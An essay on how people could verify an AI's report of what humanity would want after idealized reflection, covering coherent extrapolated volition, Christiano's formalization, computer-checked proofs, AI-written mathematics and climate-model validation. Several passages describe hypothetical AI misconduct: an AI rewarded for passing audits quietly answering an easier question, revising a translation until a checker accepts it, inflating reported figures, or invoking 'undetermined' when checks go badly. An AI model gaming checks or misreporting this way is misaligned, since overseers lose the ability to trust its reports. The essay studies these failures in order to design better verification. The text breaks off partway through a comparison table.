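# Verifying whether an AI has correctly computed the outcome of idealized reflection

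## What an AI would be claiming, and why no one can repeat the calculation

Idealized reflection is a hypothetical process in which people work out what they want with better information and more time than they really have, and make fewer errors. Several proposals in AI safety use such a process to set the aim of a very capable AI. The designers would specify the reflection process instead of listing the outcomes they want, and the AI would have to find out where that process ends and act on the result. Eventually the AI would report something of the form "on reflection, people would want X", and someone would have to decide whether to believe it.

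People normally check a calculation by repeating it. No one alive could repeat this one, because it consists of thinking that would take simulated or imaginary people centuries.

### Why define an aim this way

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the approach indirect normativity. Under the standard definition, given on the EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* page, designers specify an AI's values by reference to something like what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, rather than directly. Bostrom's reason, in chapter 13 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is that we may not know what we truly want or what is in our interest. If a superintelligence gained a decisive lead over everyone else, the values its makers had installed, including any mistakes, would shape humanity from then on.

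Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, illustrates the worry with the ancient Greeks. Had they built a superintelligence, they might have told it to maximize glorious deaths in battle. A modern team that writes in "liberal democratic values" is in a similar position if its members would want to adjust their wording after further discussion. Letting the AI's values drift does not solve this, since not every change is an improvement. Asking it to predict what civilization will think in a thousand years does not solve it either, because the AI would influence the outcome, and people might by then have damaged their own minds while trying to modify them. The Greeks would have needed a criterion for which changes of mind count as progress. The candidates for progress are changes that come from learning facts, hearing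 more arguments, or understanding oneself better.

There is also a political motive. Arbital imagines two honest physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, but both could agree to have the AI apply probability theory to the evidence. People who disagree about morals might likewise agree on a method. Arbital concedes that such agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer. I think this concession matters more for verification than its place in the entry suggests, because once an answer is out, anyone who dislikes it has a motive to doubt the calculation, and nobody can settle the dispute by redoing it.

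The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) objects that indirect normativity only postpones the problem, because philosophers have not agreed on the methodology of ethics either.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he said without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred has wanted box B all along.

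Getting from Fred's decision to his volition takes only one added fact, so we hardly notice the step. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want the code of a safe AI to look like. Now the extrapolation has to add years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions that Fred does not yet know how to ask. Different possible future Freds would write different code, but today's Fred would clearly not want an AI that covers the solar system in paperclips.

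Yudkowsky uses the term "dynamic" for the procedure that starts from a person's brain state and produces a statement of that person's volition, and he describes its inner workings as "something complicated". He also warns that the name guarantees nothing about the process, because someone could give the same name to one that replaces the person with a potted plant and reads messages into the waving leaves.

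CEV applies a dynamic to all of humankind. The 2004 text states it as a string of clauses and explains each in turn:

- *Knew more.* The extrapolated Fred has the relevant facts, so he asks for box B.
- *Thought faster.* He has longer to think and, by Yudkowsky's stipulation, thinks better too. Someone with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for getting a banana would, after another week's thought, see a simpler scheme and prefer it.
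- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. His mind-state shows that he hates Steve and that the rest is rationalization, though he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With the hatred reduced, Fred would be horrified at his earlier self. The killing is therefore no part of his volition.
- *Had grown up farther together.* People change through contact with one another, so the dynamic has to model their interactions as well as their private thoughts.
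- *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges.* Some of humanity's possible futures hang on decisions that people have not yet made. There the AI should leave the options open and wait.
- *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere.* This is not a majority vote. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might offset a minor, confused one of 60%.
- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated.* Only those desires count that Fred would want to count.
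- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted.* The dynamic may rewrite itself or replace itself entirely.

The last two clauses make the result difficult to check. They make the correct procedure depend partly on what people would want the procedure to be, which the procedure itself is supposed to determine. To check whether the AI followed the right method, a person would already need to know part of the result.

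### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky introduces three quantities to describe how an extrapolation can go badly. He calls them ad hoc and expects better theory to replace them.

Spread is the degree to which an extrapolated wish is unpredictable, intractable or random. If there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute, your volition about the banana has spread. Muddle is the degree to which a wish contradicts itself, as when you would not want the banana if you were given it but would complain if you were denied it. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. If the distance is short, you would readily agree once you heard the explanation. If it is medium, you would need extended education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. If it is long, your present self would find the wish incomprehensible.

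The greater the distance, the harder an extrapolation is to verify. At short distance, we can tell Fred about the diamond and see whether he changes his request. At long distance, his reaction carries almost no information, since a correct extrapolation would baffle him as much as a garbled one. People are therefore least able to recognize the wishes they most need an AI to find for them. Between humans, Yudkowsky would extrapolate only a short distance. He thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's decision should stand, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over his protests. But he holds that different precautions apply to a superintelligence, and CEV does extrapolate further, with a final yes-or-no check by one person, the Last Judge.

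Yudkowsky wants instructions to do something to lose force much faster than warnings against it as distance, muddle and spread increase. Suppose our remote future selves have an 80% probability of attaching huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the whole extrapolation turns out too chaotic, the young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess. An AI can therefore legitimately report under CEV that it has no usable answer, and one that always gave a confident answer would deserve some suspicion.

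### Christiano's formal version

CEV is a sketch in what its author calls poetic terms. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wanted something that one could in principle write out as mathematics. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered what was to his knowledge the first precise specification of a goal that is "not terrible", meaning that an AI which pursued it without caveats would not obviously bring about a catastrophe. He did not think it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The construction goes roughly as follows:

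1. Take one human being and write down a mathematical model of that person's brain.
2. Specify, again mathematically, a simulated environment in which the modelled person can reflect for centuries on what is good, with vast computing power to help.
3. Let the person finally output a utility function, that is, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. Call it U.
4. Give the AI the aim of making U as high as it can.

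In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano similarly defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge that world to be after idealized reflection.

The formal version removes the vagueness of "something complicated", but it requires a decision about every detail of the model and the environment. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that these decisions are ethical, though they look technical. For example, hungry people reason worse and are less charitable, which suggests leaving hunger out of the model. But the capacity to go hungry is part of what grounds human empathy, which suggests keeping it in. Over hundreds of simulated years, such a choice could change the result a great deal. I would not call this fatal, since every way of setting an AI's aim involves choices by someone. It does mean that the AI's answer is relative to one definition, and that if the definition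 is bad, the answer will be a bad guide even if the AI calculates it perfectly.

### Exactly defined and out of reach

A number can be defined exactly even when there is no hope of computing it. The same blog post offers a comparison from arithmetic. Let n be the number of primes below 2^(2^100). A short computer program defines n completely. It tests each whole number in order, adds one to a tally for each prime, and stops at the limit. There is exactly one right answer, but the limit has about 3.8 × 10^29 decimal digits, so no computer will ever finish the count.

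Mathematicians can still estimate n without listing any primes. By the prime number theorem, the number of primes below a large number x is close to x divided by its natural logarithm. Here the logarithm is about 8.8 × 10^29, and the division gives roughly the first thirty digits of n. But no known method comes close to determining whether n is odd or even.

Christiano's U is a quantity of this sort. Its definition amounts to a program that would produce U if run for long enough. The AI would reason about this program without running it, much as a mathematician reasons about n. It might use what it knows about how people revise their opinions to conclude that the simulated person would almost certainly not end up valuing paperclips above all else. An AI that is unsure about U can still prefer the action with the highest expected value, averaged over the versions of U it considers possible.

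The comparison with primes makes the AI's claim look better supported than it is. Mathematicians can prove how large the error in the estimate of n may be, but nobody has a theorem about how far a human mind drifts over several centuries of solitary thought. It is also hard to tell in advance which questions about U resemble the leading digits of n, which even a crude method gets right, and which resemble its parity. Whether people on reflection would still oppose torture looks like the first sort of question, while how they would weigh a larger future population against a happier one may well be the second.

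A future computer might be able to run a shortened version of the simulation in full, in which case the AI would have computed that version's result rather than estimated it. This would be of limited help to someone deciding whether to believe the AI's report, because no human could follow the steps of the computation, and the shortened process might reach a different result from the full one.

### What kind of statement the report is

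By comparison, when a parliament deliberates and passes a bill by 310 votes to 290, the vote determines what the parliament decided. There is no separate fact about its decision that the vote could fail to match. Clerks can still miscount the votes, and critics can still call the decision foolish or the procedure unfair.

The AI's report is a prediction about a deliberation that never took place. If the definition picks out a single answer, which is open to doubt, the AI can be wrong about what that answer is. It can also get the answer right and still give bad guidance, if the definition describes a process whose conclusions deserve no weight, as with the potted plant. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes a related objection to Christiano, arguing that even an accurate model can only tell us what a certain person would think under certain conditions, and that whether anyone ought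 to act on that is a separate question.

None of this is close to being done in full. Nobody has a mathematical model of a human brain that could be used in step 1 of Christiano's construction. Arbital describes CEV as unsuitable for a first attempt at machine intelligence because it would give the AI an open-ended mission, it is recursive, and even phrases like "know more" are complicated and value-laden. It recommends giving a first advanced AI a limited task, and suggests that people could agree in advance to try CEV afterwards.

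An AI's answer is much easier to get than the calculation that should support it. Anyone can already ask a chatbot what humanity would want after long reflection and get a fluent reply, but the question has no definite right answer unless someone has written down which process it refers to. Revising that description until the answers look sensible is also risky. Arbital warns that if a project needed a dozen tries at defining CEV, the version that finally passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

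## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Suppose an AI reports that people, on reflection, would want X, and someone asks whether it got this right. The question bundles three claims together, and any one of them can be false while the others are true:

- *The definition claim.* The written specification captures what people meant by good reflection.
- *The computation claim.* What the AI worked out is the answer to that specification, and not to some neighbouring question.
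- *The reporting claim.* The AI's statement matches what it worked out.

The definition claim would fail if people had meant reflecting together, as in CEV, but the designers had each simulated person reflect alone for two centuries. The computation claim would fail if the definition were good but the AI took a shortcut, such as adjusting today's opinion polls towards the views of better-informed respondents. The reporting claim would fail if the AI found 55% support for X and reported 80%.

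Errors can also cancel out. A shortcut might happen to correct for a bad definition, and people would then like the answer and conclude that everything had worked. So the fact that people like an answer is poor evidence for any one of the three claims.

They also need different kinds of evidence. Yudkowsky wanted designers to set up the question so that approximating the answer is a matter of simple fact. In principle, one would add new knowledge to your mind, have you think for a year, let you grow up for another fifty years, and then look at your opinions. What those opinions would be is a factual question, however hard, but whether this was the right thing to do to your mind is not factual in the same way. He concedes that it may be hard to find a procedure whose output is what we intuitively want, and people have to judge for themselves whether a procedure meets that standard.

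### A check that passes on the wrong object

Mathematicians ran into a version of this problem in October 2026, when OpenAI released 719 AI-generated manuscripts, far more than human referees could read. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) proposes a way of checking such results. It distinguishes the claim, which is what an author states, from the artefact, which is what a tool runs, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script. The verdict is what the tool returns, for example "proof accepted". A good tool's verdict on the artefact is reliable, but it is not evidence that the artefact matches the claim.

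Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. They wrote a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to put this argument into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. The model returned a proof with the correct factorization, and it passed the check. The theorem is true, but the check did not show that the original proof was valid.

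The same paper finds mismatches in OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five, so the computer checked a weaker statement. Bastounis and colleagues argue that an AI that keeps revising its translation until the checker accepts it has an incentive to replace a bad argument with a good one, and that this could happen without anyone noticing. They do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong.

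An AI that extrapolates people's wishes could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its engineers reward it for reports that pass an audit, and the auditors check only whether the statistics are in order. The AI can then do well by replacing the question "What would people conclude after centuries of reflection?" with "What do people today expect that they would conclude?", which is easier to answer and leaves tidier records. It could get every number in its report right and still have answered the wrong question.

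This swap can happen in two places. Designers may fail to write down what they mean, and the AI may then misread their text when turning it into something it can compute. Mathematicians can at least rely on Lean for the remaining step from artefact to verdict, but nobody has a comparable tool for simulated reflection.

Some of the precautions that Eigner and colleagues recommend apply directly here. People freeze the list of claims before any tool runs, so that the AI cannot substitute an easier claim. The AI translates each artefact back into a plain sentence, and people compare that sentence with the original claim. If one reading of an ambiguous claim could be true while another is false, the AI tests both.

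They tried this on the statement that the largest value of xe^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. Two of their three tools refuted the statement when 0.37 was read as exact and proved it when 0.37 was read as rounded, while the third was inconclusive. Only the person who wrote the statement can say which reading was meant. This demonstration covered only two claims, so it does not show how often the method catches mistakes. The same AI also wrote the formulations for every tool, so it could have made the same misreading each time. Still, the rule against picking the most convenient reading seems even more important for ethical words like "harm" or "settle" than for a decimal.

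### Whether the definition has a single answer

Both readings of 0.37 have an answer. A definition of idealized reflection might not have one at all.

Some of this indeterminacy is harmless. A definition can allow for what Yudkowsky calls "spread" by requiring a probability for each possible outcome. The harder problem is that there are many ways to idealize a person, and they may produce different outcomes.

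If the instruction is to give the person full information, she still has to learn things in some order, and the order may matter. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods and no bad logic but turns most altruists who read it into egoists. If she reads it early, she may interpret everything she learns afterwards as an egoist would. Before reading it, she would have called that change brainwashing, but afterwards she would call it insight. More facts don't obviously settle which description is right, because she can know exactly what the novel will do to her and still wonder whether to read it.

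The designers have to choose an idealization procedure at some point, and that choice is a value judgement that the AI cannot make for them through more computation. If they let the person choose the procedure herself, she may have conflicting views about procedures too, and the one she currently prefers may be a mistake. If they use the procedure she would choose once idealized, they first need a procedure to idealize her with. Her approval of the process afterwards is not enough to justify it, because a process that turned her into a paperclip maximizer could also leave her grateful for it.

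The philosopher David Enoch goes further and asks why a theory that bases value on people's desires should idealize those desires at all. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) summarizes his objection with an analogy to a watch. Cleaning a watch makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch, but there would be no reason to clean it if its reading determined the time. Sobel replies that idealization gives people an accurate understanding of their options. To find out which ice cream you like best, you might cleanse your palate between flavours, even though only your own liking makes a flavour your favourite.

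This seems a good defence of the "knew more" part of CEV. It helps less with "had grown up farther together", or with a conflict between two desires that remains even when the person fully knows what each would bring. Sobel is also concerned with what is good for one person, and combining the wishes of billions requires further choices.

A more modest view accepts most of these difficulties but still uses idealization as a guide to what is good, rather than a definition of it. People who are busy fending off catastrophe are badly placed to work out what they value. But they could probably describe a somewhat better situation, such as one where they had more time and faced no risk of extinction, and trust the people they would be in that situation to choose the next small improvement, and so on. Proponents of this view admit that it stops being useful once people have fixed the most obvious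 problems, and that even the early steps involve values. In a group, for instance, an early step can change who holds power.

Small steps are also easier to verify than one large jump, because people can examine a single step and object to it. But even if people approve every step, the steps could gradually add up to an outcome that the people at the start would have rejected.

### Disagreement that reflection may not remove

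Reflection might lead one person to any of several conclusions, and it might also lead different people to different conclusions, however long they reflect together. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, reject the idea that a society has a deep, perhaps hidden, objective that everyone's better self would endorse. On that view, which they associate with CEV among other work, all disagreement comes from misunderstanding. They think societies function despite conflicts that "cannot be argued away" because societies have ways of handling conflict, including shared norms about what is appropriate. If they are right, an AI that looks for a common core of human values may not find one, and if it reports one anyway, it may be imposing one group's values on the others.

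Yudkowsky was more hopeful. He expected some disputes to disappear because they rest on different guesses about facts, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. He also argued that mutual hatreds tend to cancel out, while goodwill towards everyone adds up.

The central question is how much moral disagreement comes from sources like these, and neither side has measured it. Leibo and colleagues recommend their picture mainly as a more useful way to think about governing AI, so it doesn't show that people would still disagree after centuries of reflection, but it gives some reason not to build agreement into the definition.

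CEV does not require that people would agree, since it lets the AI report that it has no usable answer. Where the definition fixes no answer, the correct report is "undetermined", which is different from failing to find an answer that exists. The number of primes below 2^(2^100) is either odd or even, and we might learn which with a better method. But if a definition leaves open the order in which people hear arguments, and the order changes the result, a better method would not help, and the designers would have to amend the definition.

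### An example: the unsettled galaxies

Yudkowsky gives a model for a more informative report. An approximate extrapolation, he suggests, might state with 99% confidence that a perfect one would show between 78% and 82% of the population agreeing on a certain proposition. He does not say which proposition. An invented one can fill the gap: most of the galaxies that humanity could reach should stay unsettled for the first thousand years. The AI's report would then be:

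*With 99% confidence, between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would agree that most reachable galaxies should stay unsettled for the first thousand years.*

No AI has produced this result, and we have no particular reason to think that people would hold this view. The example is useful because it is specific and nobody can check it by asking people.

The AI estimates that between 78% and 82% of people would agree, and it is 99% confident that the true share lies in that range. If someone could run the perfect extrapolation and got 60%, this would count heavily against the AI. The 99% covers only the computation claim. Someone who gives the definition a 70% chance of being good, and the AI a 95% chance of reporting its result faithfully, should put the chance that all three claims hold at about 66% (0.70 × 0.99 × 0.95), if these figures account for any dependence between the claims.

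Readers should also ask how the AI arrived at a range only four points wide and not twenty. Yudkowsky thinks that a whole population may be much more predictable than any one person, which is right as long as the errors about individuals are independent. If each of eight billion people independently had an 80% chance of agreeing, the share who agreed would almost never differ from 80% by more than a few thousandths of a percentage point. A four-point range must therefore reflect some other uncertainty, such as the possibility that the AI has misjudged how everyone's attitude to risk changes with long reflection. An error like that wouldn't average out over more people.

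The wording is also ambiguous. It is unclear whether a robotic probe counts as settlement, and whether the thousand years start now or with the first launch. If agreement were 80% when probes do not count and 45% when they do, "most people would agree" would be true on one reading and false on the other, and the AI should report both. Even an unambiguous 80% would not determine what to do under CEV, which also takes account of how strongly people hold their wishes.

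### What a testable report contains

Eigner and colleagues have people state the claims and the conditions for accepting them before a run begins. For the galaxies report, this suggests six things that it must contain, most of which people can fix in advance:

- *The version of the definition.* This means the exact text, with the chosen reading of each ambiguous word and a list of any versions that the designers tried and dropped. Yudkowsky would allow programmers about three tries if they could not accept the first outcome, and calls anyone who needs more incompetent. Without the list, a reader cannot tell whether the designers kept running definitions until they saw an answer they liked.
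- *The starting population.* It could be everyone alive on a given date, or only adults. Yudkowsky would start from the billions of people who exist and let the result decide whether to include chimpanzees. He also points out that infants may have no wish to grow into what adults would call a person, so it matters whether the AI extrapolates them separately or as part of the whole.
- *The approximations made.* The AI might model every individual or only a few thousand types of people. It might also have to leave out detail on purpose, because a sufficiently fine simulation of a person could itself be a person. Yudkowsky worries that avoiding such simulations could bias the results systematically, so the report should give the likely direction of any bias.
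- *The confidence.* The report needs the range, the probability, and the sources of error that the probability takes into account. A figure of 99% that assumes the approximations are sound is a much weaker statement than one that allows for their being wrong.
- *What would count against it.* Nobody will see the perfect extrapolation, so the AI has to name observations that people can actually make. It might forecast how a real group's views on space settlement will change after a month of study, or give the largest shift it expects if it reruns the extrapolation with the arguments in a different order. It should also commit itself in advance to how far a miss would lower its confidence.
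- *The conditions for answering "undetermined".* The rule might be that the AI gives this answer whenever two procedures that both satisfy the definition produce levels of agreement more than ten points apart. The number is somewhat arbitrary, but people need to choose it before the run. Otherwise the AI could retreat to "undetermined" whenever a check went badly, or give a precise percentage when the definition does not support one.

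## What trust in unreadable computations rests on: computer proofs and climate models

Even if an AI supplied all six items, its readers could not follow the computation behind the report. Mathematicians and climate scientists have faced this problem for about fifty years. They rely on unsurveyable computations, which are too long or complex for any person to follow step by step, so they have had to find other reasons to trust the results.

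### The four-colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this in 1976 by supposing it false and considering the smallest map that would need a fifth colour. They listed 1,834 small arrangements of regions and argued that such a map would have to contain at least one of them. Their program then checked that each arrangement is reducible. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) explains that a reducible arrangement is one that cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. Since the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain one of these arrangements but cannot, no such map exists.

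The program ran for more than a month. Readers could check by hand that the list is complete, as *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* points out, but they had to trust the computer for the rest.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that people do know the four-color theorem, but roughly as they know the outcome of an experiment. Mathematicians believed the theorem partly because they believed that carefully written programs reliably produce true results, which he regarded as a claim about a piece of scientific equipment. He also imagined Martian mathematicians with a brilliant colleague, Simon, who announces results too hard for them to prove. Eventually they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. An appeal to a computer has the same form, and it is better than "Simon says" only if there is evidence that the computer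 is reliable.

Paul Teller (1980), in *Computer Proof*, replied that surveyability helps people check a proof but is not part of what makes something a proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker (1980), in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof*, pointed out that mathematicians had long relied on calculations whose correctness they took partly on trust. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) sides with a later reply by the philosopher Tyler Burge. On this view, the output of Appel and Haken's program can support the same kind of knowledge as an ordinary proof, because the program automated steps that mathematicians already recognized as reasoning. The paper does not extend this to neural networks, whose workings are opaque, unless someone attaches a proof checker to them.

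None of these replies removes the need for evidence that the program worked, and such evidence is hard to get. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) cites the mathematical physicist Oscar Lanford's strict rule that anyone who uses a computer in a proof must prove the program correct and understand how the machine rounds numbers and how its operating system works.

Proof assistants such as Lean make this burden much lighter, because a small component called the kernel checks that every step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In 2005, Georges Gonthier, working with Benjamin Werner, completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, another proof assistant. It covered both the written argument and the computation, and it started from a simpler 1990s proof that needed only 633 arrangements. Readers no longer have to trust code written for this one theorem, but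 they do have to trust the kernel, which many other projects also use, as well as the hardware and their own reading of the formal statement.

### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the one grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998 with a long text and three major pieces of computer code. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After about four years their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The full proof did not appear until 2006, and *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) attributes the delay to the referees' difficulties.

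The 99% figure described how confident experts felt after years of reading. Nobody had measured how often such panels are wrong, and the figure didn't indicate where a mistake might be.

In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to check the whole proof of the Kepler conjecture with proof assistants. The team finished in 2014. A single processor can check the main argument in about five hours if the heaviest calculations are taken as given. The largest of these, a collection of inequalities, took roughly 5,000 more processor-hours. The work also led mathematicians to reorganize the proof, and *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) lists corrections to the original. So the referees were right about the theorem, although they had missed some errors in the text.

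### A 200-terabyte proof and a small checker

Can one colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5, all get the same colour? Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that the answer is no. A colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included. There are 2^7825 ways to colour that many numbers, a figure with 2,356 digits, so no computer could have tried them all. The method works like this:

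1. Give each number a variable that is true for red and false for blue. Each triple then produces two conditions: its numbers are not all red, and they are not all blue.
2. Split the problem into a very large number of cases. A search program looks for a colouring in each case, and it logs every new condition that it derives until it reaches a contradiction.
3. Run a separate checker through the log to confirm that each new condition follows from earlier ones by a simple rule.

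The search took about two days on 800 processor cores and used elaborate rules of thumb to choose what to try next. The checker does not need these rules. The log came to almost 200 terabytes, and Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild it. A bug in the search program may produce a log that fails the check, but it cannot make a false statement pass, as Eigner and colleagues observe of this arrangement in general.

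The checker could also have bugs. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second run, using a checker that its designers had formally proved correct. This checker confirmed in 12 minutes that the million cases covered every possibility, then spent 2,608 days of processor time confirming that each case was contradictory. It never needed more than 67 megabytes of memory. The search had taken 508 days of processor time. Checking took about five times as much, but it let people trust the result without trusting the search program.

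According to the paper, the result holds only if the translation into true-or-false conditions is correct. In this case, a reader can check the translation in a few minutes because each triple has only two conditions.

### AI-written mathematics

AI systems have made unread proofs much more common, and the early record was mixed. In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company thought at least five were likely correct after hearing from experts,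 but one it had been confident in was wrong.

The largest test so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Eigner and colleagues quote the repository's warning about the others, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), so later counts give 719. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. All three came from a group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Accounts differ on who caught the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*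 relays the company's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits experts.

The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that lack Lean proofs. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof.

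Even the results with Lean proofs need some human reading, because Lean checks the proof but not whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched. Experts can usually check this for a well-known problem, because the statement is short even when the proof is very long.

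Outsiders also lack part of the model's track record. OpenAI gave it roughly 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants the company to publish the ones it failed to solve as well, which would show where the model is weak. To judge how far to trust its confidence, people would need to know how often it thought it had a proof and was wrong. They would need the same information about an AI that reports what people would conclude on reflection.

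Later that month OpenAI released even less when it announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reported that the company was withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Everyone else had little more than the company's word. The public would be in the same position with an AI's report on idealized reflection if only the AI's makers could inspect the computation.

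### Climate models

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and calculates, in short time steps, how heat, air and water move between the cells. No person could follow all of the arithmetic. A proof assistant cannot confirm that the world will warm by two degrees either, because that claim is about the world and does not follow from axioms.

Climate modellers distinguish verification from validation. To verify a model, they establish that the program solves its equations properly. They can run it on simple cases with known solutions, refine the grid to see whether the results converge, and check that the program conserves energy. Validation is establishing that the model matches the world closely enough for its purpose. A model can pass verification and still fail validation if it correctly solves the wrong equations.

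Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* that a model of nature cannot be fully validated. They said the same of verification, which they used in the stronger sense of showing that a model is true. Natural systems are open, so modellers never know every influence on them and must estimate quantities they cannot measure. Different models can fit the same observations, and errors within one model can offset each other for decades and then stop doing so. In their view, a good match with observations confirms a model to some degree but never establishes that it is correct.

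Partial confirmation can still be valuable. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with later measurements. Ten were consistent with the warming that occurred. A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because the modellers guessed wrong about future emissions. When Hausfather and colleagues corrected for differences in forcing (the change in the planet's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences), 14 were consistent.

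Corrections made after the event can make almost any forecast look accurate. This correction is more credible than most because scientists could estimate the actual forcing separately from the temperatures they were trying to predict. An AI might similarly say that its forecast of a group's opinions failed only because the group received different information than the AI had assumed. People should accept this excuse only if they recorded what information the group received and the AI had said beforehand how that information would affect the forecast.

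The result also covers only 17 projections of a single quantity, and a model that gets the global average right may still predict rainfall in one region poorly.

### Opacity and reliability

In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if, roughly, the person does not then know all the parts of it that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know them all, given the kind of being they are. A long climate simulation is essentially opaque to humans, and a simulation of centuries of reflection would be too.

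Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque simulation because the simulation is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Robustness analysis checks whether different models lead to the same result, but agreement is weaker evidence when the models share code, as many climate models do.

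John Symons and Ramón Alvarado take a more conservative position in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation* (2019). They argue that although people in everyday life may accept what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt, scientists should not give simulations the same default trust. Trust in a simulation has to rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory. The two views would probably lead to the same verdict on many climate questions. They could differ where theory is missing, because a good track record might then be enough for a reliabilist but not for Symons and Alvarado.

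Earl Conee and Richard Feldman set out an older objection to reliabilism in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998). Any single process belongs to many types, and its reliability depends on which type one counts. Suppose an AI has made 10,000 forecasts of people's opinions and 95% were right. Its report on the unsettled galaxies is another forecast by this AI, which suggests 95% reliability, but it is also a forecast of what people would think after centuries of reflection, and no forecasts of that type have been scored. Durán and Formanek's evidence from past implementations is useful here only if someone can show that the easier forecasts resemble the harder ones in the ways that affect accuracy.

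### Which of these supports idealized reflection has

| Support | Computer proofs | Climate models | Idealized reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trusted checker | Yes | No | Only for parts that people can state formally |
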